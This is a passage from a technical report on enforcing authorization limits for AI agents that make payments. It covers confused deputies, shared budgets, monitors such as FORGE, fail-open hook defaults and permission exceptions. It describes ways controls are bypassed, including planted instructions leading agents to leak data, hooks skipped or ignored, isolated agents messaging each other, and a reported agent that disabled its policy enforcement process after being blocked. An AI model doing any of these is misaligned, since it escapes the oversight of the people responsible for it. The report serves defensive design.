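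Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. Similarly, giving the treasury agent payment rights turns every existing channel to that agent into a possible route to a payment, even though the invoice agent has not changed. The company should therefore redraw the graph whenever any agent gains authority.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition formally. Let *R* be the set of pairs (*who*, *what*) for which access is legitimate. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a requester and

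(requester, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so it answers. For payments, the pairs have to be narrower than "may use the bank account." Otherwise, a requester who may pay a registered supplier 4,200 euros would also pass the test when asking to send 50,000 euros to a stranger.

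Language models are particularly easy to exploit as deputies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to their training, which generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. The original request may not come from an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats instructions hidden in an email or web page as a variant of the same problem, because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the authority of the person who set the task. If such an email leads the invoice agent to message the treasury agent, there are two deputies in a row, and the second receives what looks like an ordinary request from a fellow agent.

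If the bank requires a grant, the treasury agent cannot pay on the strength of a message alone.

### Whose identity reaches the target

The treasury agent is one kind of helper, and the company's inventory of routes should cover at least five kinds. They differ in whose name appears on the request and whose rights allow it to succeed.

| Who acts for the agent | Identity on the request | Authority behind it | What the company's control receives |
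|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent it starts | The parent agent's if they share a credential, otherwise the subagent's | The parent's, or part of it | The subagent's tool calls, if the control covers them |
| A peer agent it messages | The peer's | The peer's own rights | The message at most, unless the control covers the peer |
| An agent hosted by a vendor | The vendor's, or an account the company gave the vendor | Whatever the company has allowed the vendor | The outgoing message at most |
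| An unregistered agent run by an employee | The employee's | All of the employee's rights | Often nothing |
| Ordinary software that trusts its output | The software's own account | The software's rights | A file change or some text |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one access token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for somebody else. In impersonation, the target service cannot tell the helper from the person it represents. In delegation, the helper keeps its own identity and the token usually names both. Delegation gives the service more to check, but either kind of token can grant too much access.

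**Subagents.** An agent often starts subagents to handle parts of its task. If they share its credential, the bank cannot tell them apart, and each one can do everything the parent can. *DelegateGuard* (2026) instead starts from a grant based on the user's authorization. The grant limits the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and how many times agents may delegate further. A parent can narrow any of these limits when it delegates but can never widen them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that each delegation should be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human.

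The control also has to run when a subagent calls a tool. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter written by an employee of an agent-security vendor, Claude Code's hooks fire for subagents' calls. A company that relies on this should test the version it uses. Subagents may also keep running after someone terminates their supervising agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls these "orphaned instances" and argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work already under way.

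**Peer agents.** When the treasury agent pays, the bank receives that agent's identity, and the request may not mention the invoice agent. A token can list earlier participants, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2020 standard treats these entries as informational only and does not define how to validate the chain across successive exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across existing token types. Both documents are draft proposals, so for now the company should not assume that its bank or software suppliers can check a long chain.

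The inventory also needs to include the channels through which agents can reach one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The inventory should therefore list every place that two agents can both write to and read from, including shared folders and caches, rather than only the approved connections between agents.

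**Vendor-hosted agents.** Suppose the company lets a vendor's agent issue refunds from the company's bank account. The invoice agent messages the vendor's agent, and the refund request goes to the bank from the vendor's servers, outside the company's isolation boundary. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network and security company Cloudflare, treats a remote tool server as a separate enforcement boundary with its own access to other systems. The company can limit what the vendor's account may do at the bank, or it can check each message to the vendor as if it were a refund. Checking messages works only if they have a fixed format that a rule can parse.

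**Unregistered agents.** An accountant might install an agent on a laptop and sign it in to the bank's website to save time. The bank would then treat the agent as the accountant. A search for stray credentials would find nothing wrong, because the accountant is supposed to have that login. The invoice agent could still reach the laptop agent through an ordinary email. Asking staff which agents they use will help, but a check at the bank that also applies to employees is more dependable because it works even if the company doesn't know the agent exists.

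The nightly payment job is ordinary software with no language model, but it is still a confused deputy. It presents its own credential for every line in the file, regardless of who wrote the line, much as Hardy's compiler wrote to whichever file a customer named.

### A limit shared by three agents

Narrowing each subagent's permissions does not limit what the subagents can do together. Suppose the company asks an agent to arrange an office move for no more than 10,000 euros. The agent starts three subagents, for furniture, wiring and removals, and the control allows each to spend up to 5,000 euros. Each subagent requests a payment of 4,000 euros, which is within its own limit, but the three payments total 12,000 euros.

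Every request is below the subagent's limit, so a control that tracks spending per agent approves all three, and the company spends 12,000 euros. A running total for each supplier would not help, because the suppliers are different. A fourth subagent would raise the maximum possible spend from 15,000 to 20,000 euros. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

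The control needs one record for the whole task. Let *B* be the task's budget, *S* the total already approved and *a* the amount of the new request. The control approves the payment only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *B*,

and then changes the recorded total to *S* + *a*.

| Request | Total before | Total if approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, 4,000 euros | 0 | 4,000 | Approve |
| Wiring, 4,000 euros | 4,000 | 8,000 | Approve |
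| Removals, 4,000 euros | 8,000 | 12,000 | Refuse |

This works if the requests arrive one after another. If all three arrive together, three copies of the control may each read a total of zero and approve, because 4,000 is less than 10,000. Each then writes 4,000 as the new total. The company has spent 12,000 euros, but its record shows 4,000, so a later request for another 6,000 would also pass.

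The comparison and the update have to form one indivisible step, as with the bank's check of a grant. One method is compare-and-set, in which the control writes the new total only if the record hasn't changed since the control read it. All three requests may still start by reading zero, but only one can write 4,000. The other two fail and start again from the new total. One raises it to 8,000, and the last then calculates 12,000 and is refused. The company could also send all the requests through a single process that handles them in order. Silverlock specifies both methods for recording changes to a task's permissions, and blocks the work if a conflict or timeout leaves the result uncertain.

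Neither method chooses sensibly among the three payments. If the removals request arrives first, the company may get a van but no wiring. The record can only keep the total below the limit, though a person can set priorities.

The record is also useless if an agent can choose which task a payment belongs to. The removals subagent could label its request as a new task and start from zero. The software that starts the original task should therefore assign the task's identifier and bind it to every subagent's credentials. A peer agent or a vendor's agent that pays through a different control won't update the record, which is another reason to put the check at the bank or at a payment service that everybody has to use.

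A company that cannot maintain a shared record could divide the budget in advance. If each of the three subagents can spend at most 3,333 euros, together they cannot exceed 10,000, even if they have no contact with one another or with a central service. But this would block all three payments of 4,000 euros, although two of them fit the budget. A subagent that starts its own subagents would also have to divide its share again.

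### FORGE: rules about the history of several agents

Some combinations of agents' actions are harmful even though no amount exceeds a limit. For example, one agent reads an invoice from a stranger, another reads the suppliers' bank details, and both report to a third agent, which emails an outside address. The third agent has not opened either file, so a check on its own tool calls may find nothing unusual.

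*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that evaluates an action together with the events that may have influenced it. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as nodes in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means the second may depend on the first, and the arrows follow messages from one agent to another. Before an action runs, FORGE's monitor collects all the events that lead to it and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases.

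One such rule blocks an action that sends something outside the organization if the action's history includes both untrusted input and sensitive data. The two labels spread along the arrows, so an event that depends on untrusted input also counts as untrusted, as does anything that depends on that event. In the example, both labels reach the email through the other agents' reports, and FORGE blocks it whether or not the language model recognizes that anything is wrong.

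Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system in which five specialized agents look for links between drugs and health outcomes. The rules allowed an agent to query a government database of drug labels only if a supervisor had given that agent approval in that session and the user it was acting for had the right role. Over 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries. With FORGE they made none, and the final answers were correct in all 15 runs either way. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because agents tried the query, were refused, obtained approval and tried again. This is good evidence that FORGE can enforce a procedure that agents tend to skip, but nobody in the experiment was trying to get around the monitor.

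FORGE interfered more with the agent's work on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Kairos also used. The single agent tested there already had a defense that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE's provenance rules reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 83.7% to 62.5% in runs without an attack and from 72.5% to 63.8% in runs with one.

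In another deployment, Palumbo and colleagues divided one person's assistant into four agents, one each for private matters, the person's manager, a project team and an outside client. They permitted four of the 12 directions in which one agent could query another. The manager's agent could ask the private agent when the person was free. The private agent's first reply mentioned medical appointments and a family dinner, and FORGE blocked it. The second reply gave only the times.

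A list of permitted pairs is easy to review, but the pairs can form chains. In this deployment, the client's agent could query the project agent, which could query the private one. The rules therefore have to check what each agent sends back as well as who is asking. Some of those checks used a language model to judge the reply, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded disclosure could get past it.

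#### What FORGE assumes about its observations

FORGE guarantees that an action its rules forbid will never run, provided there is complete mediation and the recorded facts accurately describe the events, their connections and the identities involved. Palumbo and colleagues call the second condition faithful observation.

An extra arrow in the graph may cause FORGE to refuse a harmless action, but a missing arrow can make a harmful action appear to have an innocent history. FORGE collects its information by wrapping the functions that agent frameworks use to call models and tools, along with two common libraries for web requests, so it does not record network connections that a program opens by other means. If two agents exchanged text through a channel that FORGE didn't cover, the arrow between them would be missing, and an email that depended on that text could pass. A company that uses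 FORGE therefore has to find the channels between its agents before it can rely on the rules.

The same limitation affects shared budgets. One of FORGE's rules for a coding agent totals the lines the agent has edited since the last security scan and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000. A similar rule could total payments. But the monitor waits only for events that may have influenced the action it is judging. If three subagents request payments simultaneously without having heard from one another, none of their requests appears in the others' histories. The monitor may approve each payment before it has recorded the other two, so the company would still need the indivisible update.

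### The Agent Access Model: permissions that can only shrink

Cloudflare's design avoids some of the difficulty of tracking who influenced whom. Silverlock treats all the work done for one task, including the work of subagents, as a single unit with a single set of permissions. The maximum is fixed when the task starts, at whatever both the approved template for that kind of task and the authority of the person or system starting it allow. After that, the permissions can only shrink. If *P*ₖ is the set of permissions after the *k*th step, then

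*P*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₖ.

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. The company lists in advance the events that trigger it, such as reading protected data, and the permissions that each event removes. Not even a person can restore a removed permission during the task. Work that needs that permission has to start as a new task in a fresh environment, with any protected data labeled at least as restrictively as before.

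In Silverlock's example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It may also contact the processor's support desk about certain problems. When the report arrives, the software withholds it from the model until the connections to the processor and the support desk are closed and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One of the ledgers contains planted text that instructs the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the tool check and the network both block it. The summary could not carry the account history either, because its fixed format has numerical totals and no free text.

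FORGE would judge each action by its own history, so a subagent that had never received the report could still contact the support desk. Under the Agent Access Model, that subagent loses the connection along with every other agent on the task. This will block some harmless work, as Silverlock concedes. In return, an unrecorded transfer matters less, because a subagent that received the report that way would have no outside connection through which to send it on. This advantage disappears if the recipient belongs to a different task with its own permissions.

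Silverlock presents a reference architecture but reports no measurements of it. The author works for a company that sells the kind of network platform the design calls for. Like FORGE's guarantee, the ratchet depends on mediation that nothing bypasses. The ratchet's main purpose is to prevent data leaks, so the office move would still need a record of its budget. However, a remaining budget that can only decrease fits the same pattern.

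The design also assumes that each task has one source of authority, which Silverlock admits is often untrue of agents that serve a team. Suppose a finance director and a clerk share an assistant, but only the director is allowed to see the payroll. If the assistant has read the payroll for the director and the clerk then asks about next month's costs, a useful answer may disclose salaries. The company can give each person a separate assistant or restrict the shared one to what both are allowed to see, but either choice makes the assistant less useful. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem. Stored answers make the problem worse, because the assistant can repeat to the clerk something it worked out for the director without opening the payroll again, and a control that checks only access to the payroll would not prevent this.

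## What happens when the control fails

A control that covers every route to a payment can still fail to return a decision when a request arrives, perhaps because it is restarting. The enforcement point holding the payment then has to act without one. The control fails open if the enforcement point lets the payment proceed, and fails closed if it refuses.

### One payment through six failures

Suppose the invoice company relaxes its rule for new suppliers. The control now returns the verdict "ask" for a payment above 5,000 euros, instead of refusing it, and a clerk decides. A forged invoice arrives, and the agent proposes paying 7,200 euros to a supplier added four days ago. A clerk who looked into it would refuse. The payment tool, which is the enforcement point, waits up to ten seconds for the control's verdict and up to four hours for the clerk's decision.

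| What goes wrong | What the payment tool receives | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control is down | A connection error | Pays at once | Refuses |
| The control is slow | Nothing for ten seconds, then "ask" | Pays before the verdict arrives | Refuses, and ignores the late verdict |
| The control is overloaded | A "too busy" error | Pays at once | Refuses |
| The control has not loaded its rules | An error, or "allow" if the control approves whatever no rule forbids | Pays | Refuses after an error, but pays after an "allow" |
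| The control cannot parse the payment | An error | Pays, and will pay every similar request | Refuses, and will refuse every similar request |
| The clerk is away | "Ask," then nothing for four hours | Pays after four hours | Refuses after four hours |

Under the fail-open rule, the forger is paid in all six cases. The fail-closed rule prevents the payment in five. In the sixth, the control has no rules loaded but still returns a valid approval, so the control has to report an error until it has loaded its rules.

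Kubernetes has had a related problem. Companies can register checks that its server must consult before creating or changing anything, but the server loads those registrations only after it starts. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, for version 1.36, calls this a "bootstrap gap." Until a registration loads, the server doesn't consult the check, and any instruction to refuse requests when the check fails has no effect. The remedy is an optional feature that reads policies from files on the server's disk. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the proposal behind it, requires these policies to be active before the server handles its first request.

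A parsing failure can last much longer than an outage. If the bank introduces a new format for instant payments and nobody updates the control to read it, a fail-open payment tool will send every instant payment unchecked. A monitor that tests only whether the control is running would not detect the problem.

The control needs separate time limits for people and programs, because ten seconds is too short for a clerk and four hours is too long for a program. Under the fail-open rule, a forger can get a payment approved by sending the invoice just before a holiday. The fail-closed rule delays some legitimate payments, but the company can reduce these delays by naming a second approver. When someone approves a payment, the control should check it again because its earlier checks may be out of date.

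### The rule at the enforcement point

A control that is down can't refuse anything, so the outcome depends on the component waiting for it. Let *v* be whatever the payment tool has received when the time limit expires. The two rules are:

- fail-closed: pay only if *v* = allow;
- fail-open: pay unless *v* = deny.

A payment tool can be written to pay only if the control returns "allow," or to pay unless it returns "deny." The two rules give the same results as long as the control always returns one of those verdicts, so ordinary use would not reveal which rule a programmer had written. They differ when the control returns nothing, an error, a garbled reply or an unfamiliar verdict. If the company adds an "ask" verdict to the control without updating the payment tool, a tool that uses the second rule will pay whenever the control returns "ask."

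Envoy, a widely used network proxy, can query an outside authorization service before it forwards a request. According to Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)*, for version 1.37, only the status "OK" allows the request. But if the service reports an internal error, a separate setting determines whether Envoy lets the request through.

### Documented defaults

Software for running servers and software for running coding agents tend to have opposite defaults.

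| Software | Default when the check fails | Default time limit | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Refuse | 10 seconds | September 2026 for the default, version 1.35 for the time limit |
| Envoy external authorization | Refuse | 0.2 seconds | Version 1.13.4 for the default, April 2026 for the time limit |
| Cursor hooks | Allow | Set by the platform | September 2026 |
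| Claude Code hooks | Allow after most script errors | 10 minutes for a script | July 2026 |

An admission webhook is an outside service that Kubernetes calls before it creates, changes or deletes something. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* allows time limits from 1 to 30 seconds and treats a late answer as a failure. An administrator can change the failure policy from "Fail," which rejects the request, to "Ignore," which lets it continue. An older version of Envoy's *External Authorization* describes a similar choice, with refusal as the default. The current version gives a time limit of 200 milliseconds.

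Add-ons can reverse these defaults. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* states that version 2.13 of the software, which adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs, registers its checks with "Ignore." An auditor therefore has to read the setting on each installed check.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's *Hooks* explains that if a hook crashes, times out or returns an invalid reply, the action goes ahead unless the developer has turned on a setting called `failClosed`. Cursor recommends turning it on for security-critical hooks that check MCP tools. The setting is probably off by default because hooks are also used for tasks such as formatting code and collecting statistics, and few developers would want a broken formatting script to stop their work. However, the same default applies to a script that controls access to a bank account.

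In Claude Code, a hook script blocks an action by returning exit code 2 to the program that started it. According to Anthropic's guide, the action proceeds after any other nonzero code. Many programs return 1 after an error, so a hook script that crashes would usually let the action proceed. A hook can also send the action to a web service, but an HTTP status code alone can't block it, so a "403 Forbidden" reply with an empty body would let the action through. Newer releases reportedly include a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails, so a company should check which version it runs.

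If a Claude Code hook finishes successfully without returning a decision, the action is not automatically approved. The usual permission rules still apply, according to Anthropic's reference page.

The phrase "fail open" can mislead. Anthropic uses it for a filter that selects which shell commands trigger a hook. When the filter can't parse a command, it "fails open" by running the hook, so the command receives more checking. An auditor who reads that a component fails open has to find out whether an action or a check goes ahead when the component fails.

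Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a guide covering Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, describes hooks in general as fail-open after errors, network faults and timeouts, and as poorly suited to mandatory policy. A company can improve on the defaults with a small wrapper script that runs the rule script, sets its own time limit and blocks the action unless the rule script returns a clear approval. The wrapper would handle a crash in the rule script, but the wrapper could also crash.

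### When Cursor ignored "ask"

An enforcement point can also receive a valid answer and ignore it. *Hooks*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes hooks that returned "ask" before a shell command. Cursor 2.1.50 asked the user for approval, but version 2.4.21 ran the command immediately, even though its settings panel showed that it had received "ask." In a second thread, *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*, Cursor said this was a known bug and that hooks could enforce only "deny."

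Cursor may not have fully fixed the bug. In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct asked Cursor to honor all three verdicts. A July 2026 copy of that thread includes a reply from Cursor's staff that a bug ticket was still open for the general hook that runs before every tool. According to the September documentation, this hook accepts "ask" but doesn't enforce it. When a hook returns "ask" before a subagent starts, Cursor treats the answer as "deny." For shell commands and MCP tools, the documentation lists "ask" as a valid answer with no warning. Cursor may have fixed those two hooks, but the documentation doesn't mention a fix.

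Turning on `failClosed` would not have solved this problem, because the hook had neither crashed nor timed out and its reply was valid. According to the *Capability Matrix* of a tool that adapts hooks for several coding agents, Cursor 3 treated "ask" as "allow" in every version checked, up to 3.2.16. The tool therefore changes "ask" to "deny" before Cursor receives it. The user loses the chance to approve the command, but the command doesn't run without approval. The invoice company could do the same with any verdict its payment tool doesn't support.

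An action can go ahead despite a control's refusal if the refusal is malformed. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported that Cursor ran a command after the hook returned a refusal in invalid JSON. Cursor responded that failing open, or allowing the action when the hook fails, is "the wrong default" for security hooks. The current `failClosed` setting covers this case, but developers have to turn it on.

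No failure setting helps if the software never calls the hook. *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* reports this for hooks with `failClosed` turned on, although Cursor does not appear to have confirmed it. Cursor's documentation also lists cases where hooks are designed not to run. Cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment, where no hooks run, and they don't support the hook dedicated to MCP tools. If the invoice company put its payment rule only in that hook, the rule would work on an employee's computer but not in the cloud.

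Requiring a grant at the bank gives better protection. If nothing calls the hook, nobody issues a grant, and the bank refuses the payment.

### Ten actions a day

Suppose the company's agents attempt 10,000 actions a day and the control is available 99.9% of the time. If the actions are spread evenly, the expected number during outages is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

With fail-open rules, about 10 actions a day go through unchecked, while with fail-closed rules the company refuses about 10 a day, including many the control would have allowed.

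An average of 10 affected actions a day can mislead, because outages often come all at once. Availability of 99.9% allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. If all of it happened in one night, about 3,650 actions would go through unchecked or be refused.

Which rule costs less depends on the actions. Let *q* be the share that the control would have refused, *H* the loss from one of those actions and *D* the cost of wrongly refusing a proper one. Failing closed costs less on average if

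*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*.

If the control normally refuses one action in 1,000, and a wrongly refused action costs 5 euros of a clerk's time, failing closed is cheaper when *H* is more than 4,995 euros. The forged payment of 7,200 euros exceeds that threshold, but the cost of a badly formatted file would be far below it.

During an outage, *q* may also be much higher than usual, because some failures are deliberate. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA gq3v vvhj 96j6* describes a flaw in Envoy's authorization check that let a requester get past the check by causing an error, if Envoy was set to fail open. If one action in ten during an outage is improper, the threshold falls to 45 euros.

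A second copy of the control, called a replica, can reduce the number of failures. If each replica is unavailable 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are unavailable for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or one part in a million. The expected number of affected actions falls to

10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 a day,

or one every 100 days. The payment tool has to try the second replica before its own time limit expires, or the extra copy won't help.

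### Why replicas fail together

Replicas often share a policy file, a database, a security certificate and a software version. An error in any of these can stop both. Suppose that a tenth of each replica's downtime comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent. Both replicas are then unavailable for about

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

of the time. That is about one action a day, 100 times as many as the independent calculation gives. A third replica would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would stop that one too. For a payment in a format the control can't parse, any number of identical replicas would return the same error.

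Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives several examples of checks that depend on each other or on themselves. If two webhooks check each other's programs and both stop, neither can start again, because each needs the other's approval. A single webhook can also block its own recovery if it admits only programs with a certain label and its own program lacks that label. When a machine running one copy of the webhook fails, Kubernetes tries to move that copy to another machine, and the remaining copy rejects the move.

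An infrastructure failure can also make the control fail by overloading it. According to Kubernetes, when machines or whole data center zones go down, the system updates the status of many programs at once. These updates can trigger webhooks and overload them just when the system needs to redirect traffic.

An agent can create a similar surge on its own. Suppose each replica can handle 10 requests a second, and the invoice agent starts enough subagents to send 12. With both replicas running, each handles 6. If one fails, the other receives all 12 and leaves 2 unanswered every second. If the subagents keep retrying, 20 requests are waiting after ten seconds and more of them exceed the time limit, so the first replica's failure has made the second unreliable too.

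Under fail-open rules, the excess requests would go through unchecked, so an agent could weaken the control just by working quickly. Under fail-closed rules, one busy agent could block everyone else's payments. The company can limit how many requests each agent may send and make the software wait longer after each failed attempt. It should apply these limits before requests reach the control.

The company should count actual outcomes rather than rely only on estimates like these. Envoy separately counts denials, errors, and requests it allowed despite an error. Kubernetes records whether a request was rejected by the check or because the check could not be reached. The company should make the same distinction for payments, because a log that records only "allowed" would hide which payments went through unchecked.

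### When refusal does the harm

Failing closed is safe only if nothing bad happens while an action waits. That is a reasonable assumption for most invoices, but not for a hospital agent that pages the doctor on call when a blood test shows a dangerous result, or a factory agent that can close a valve to stop a gas leak. If the control is down and the enforcement point blocks the page or the valve command, someone may be hurt. The outage and the emergency may even have the same cause, such as a power failure. Kubernetes advises designers to exempt the system's own responses to unavoidable incidents from webhooks, so that a slow or failing check doesn't delay recovery.

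This is a good argument for letting some actions proceed without a decision, but not for making the whole control fail open. Kubernetes (2022) suggests that critical controls fail closed, while less critical ones may fail open. Setting the default for each action rather than for each control is more precise, because a single control may govern both a shutdown and a restart.

| Action | If it wrongly goes ahead | If it waits an hour | Default when the control fails |
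|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | The money may be lost | Usually no harm | Hold or refuse |
| Delete customer records | The records may be lost | Usually no harm | Refuse |
| Page the doctor on call | The doctor loses a few minutes | A patient may get worse | Allow and record |
| Close the gas valve | Production stops | The leak continues | Allow and record |
| Reopen the gas valve | Gas may leak again | Production stays stopped | Refuse |

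An action that fails open, meaning the agent can still take it when the control is down, needs a narrow tool. A tool for closing a valve in an emergency should only be able to close that valve, because a general tool for sending commands to the factory would let the agent take other actions by describing them as emergencies. Even the narrow tool carries a risk, since anyone who can take down the control could then use the agent to close the valve and stop production.

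For actions between these extremes, the enforcement point can keep a small fallback policy that works without the control. The invoice company's payment tool might allow payments of up to 500 euros to any supplier that has been on the register for over a year, up to 2,000 euros a day in total. This would keep small suppliers paid during an outage while limiting the possible loss. The total should apply per day rather than per outage, because otherwise an agent that could cause outages would get a new allowance with each one. The payment tool would also need its own copy of the register, stored where the agent can't edit it. That copy might still include a supplier the company removed an hour earlier. If the bank requires grants, the payment tool also needs a key to issue them, which gives the company a second key to protect. The bank could accept that key only for payments within the fallback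 limits.

Kubernetes recommends that webhooks that add missing settings to a request fail open, and that a later check validate the final result. At the invoice company, a service that adds an accounting code to each payment could also fail open, as long as the final check refuses payments that break the rules and itself fails closed.

It is often best to hold a payment until the control recovers. The payment tool stores the request, tells the agent that the payment is pending, and submits the request to the control once it is working again. Refusing the payment outright might lead the agent to look for another way to pay. The control should check each held payment against current information, because a clerk may have already paid the invoice. The payment tool should also submit held requests gradually, because hundreds at once could overload the control as soon as it restarts.

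## Overrides, exceptions and changes to the control

A control can stop being the only route to an action even when it works correctly, because someone with the authority to do so has exempted certain actions from it. The exception usually seems reasonable at the time. A developer might let routine commands run without approval, or an administrator might turn off the checks for a weekend to move the supplier register to a new server. Unlike an outage, an exception produces no error, and it can remain in place long after people have forgotten the reason for it.

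### A hook that auto-approved calls skip

Docker Agent, Docker's program for running AI agents, offers a hook named `pre_tool_use`. In March 2026, Docker's documentation described the hook as firing "Before a tool call executes," so a company could reasonably have put its payment rule there. The November 2026 version of Docker's *Hooks* describes it as an approval helper that is "skipped on auto-approved calls." It isn't clear whether the program changed or only the description.

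According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker Agent applies deny rules first, then allow rules, then "ask" rules. If no rule matches, the session's safety mode decides, and the `pre_tool_use` hook runs only if the mode's answer is to ask. If the invoice company puts its 5,000-euro limit for new suppliers in this hook, a 7,200-euro payment to a new supplier will skip the limit when no rule matches and the safety mode allows the payment.

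| Settings | Does the hook run? | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Balanced" mode, no matching rule | Yes | The hook refuses it |
| "Autonomous" mode, no matching rule | No | It goes through |
| An allow rule matches the payment tool | No | It goes through |
| "Strict" mode, an "ask" rule matches the payment tool | No | A clerk decides without the hook's check |

The last row is easy to miss. An administrator might add an "ask" rule to make payments safer and thereby remove the automatic check.

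Anyone who relies on `pre_tool_use` for a mandatory rule should move the rule to `tool_guard`, a newer hook that runs on every call before any approval, and then test it in autonomous mode with a payment that the rule should block. Docker's experimental WebAssembly version doesn't support `tool_guard` yet. Docker's page still includes a sample `pre_tool_use` script for blocking dangerous shell commands, but the script would not run in autonomous mode.

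Claude Code has a hook with almost the same name, `PreToolUse`, which does run on auto-approved calls. A separate function, `canUseTool`, does not run on them, and Anthropic warns that checks placed there are "silently bypassed." A developer who moved a rule from Claude Code to Docker Agent by matching hook names would lose part of the rule's coverage.

### Why people turn off the prompts

Many exceptions begin when people tire of answering prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Most of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad as allowing everything, because an interpreter runs any script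 it is given. If the invoice company allowed Python so the agent could convert scans, the rule would also allow a script that pays a supplier.

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that wouldn't explain why they did worse as the session went on.

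A "don't ask again" button can turn an approval given out of this fatigue into a permanent rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Asking people to write rules in advance may not be better. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies people wrote blocked less overreach than either human or automated review of each action.

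*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists auto-approval as a factor in 80 of 290 incident reports. This doesn't show how risky auto-approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. In 31 reports the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

### New tools and leftover modes

An allow rule written for today's tools may also cover tools that don't exist yet. In Docker Agent, the pattern `bank_*` matches every tool whose name begins with "bank_". Suppose the invoice company allows this pattern when the bank's tool server can only report balances. If the bank later adds a refund tool called `bank_refund`, the agent can use it without an approval prompt. Adding an "ask" rule for refunds would make no difference because Docker Agent applies the allow rule first, so the administrator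 has to narrow the allow rule.

Claude Code ignores an allow rule that is only a wildcard, and it accepts wildcards for connected tools only when they follow a specific server's name. This prevents a rule for one server from covering another, but the server can still add tools that match the rule.

It is safer to refuse every new tool until somebody has added it to the inventory of routes. Docker's "restricted" mode comes close to this by refusing any call that isn't labeled safe, unless an allow rule matches. But Docker counts a tool as safe if its description marks it as read-only, so a refund tool wrongly marked read-only would still run. The company should therefore keep its own list of reviewed tools and review a tool again when its description changes.

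A maintenance mode can also stay on after the maintenance ends. Suppose an administrator starts a session in autonomous mode on Saturday to move the supplier register, then sets the default back to balanced on Sunday. Docker keeps a session's stored mode when the session is resumed, so if an employee resumes Saturday's session on Monday, it will still be autonomous, and so will any subagents it starts. To prevent this, the company could do maintenance in a separate environment that has no connection to the bank, and delete that environment afterwards.

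### The control's own files and processes

Each of these exceptions is a setting stored somewhere. If the agent can edit the setting, it can give itself the exception, and changing the control becomes a route to every effect that the control governs. The company therefore has to protect the parts of the control as carefully as the bank account:

- the rules, and the data they use, such as the dates suppliers joined;
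- the hook settings and the scripts that the hooks run;
- the stored safety mode;
- the enforcement process, and whatever restarts it after a crash;
- the keys that sign grants and new rules.

Jozu claims that an agent in its early tests disabled the policy enforcement process after a policy blocked its task (Help Net Security, *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*). The company sells a product meant to prevent this.

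Anthropic's Claude Code protects a list of paths, including its own settings folder and the stored copy of an organization's policy and its signature. An allow rule in a settings file cannot approve changes to these paths in advance. But the mode that skips permission prompts also removes this protection, so a user who chooses it lets the agent change the rules as well as take the actions they govern. Administrators can disable that mode through centrally managed settings.

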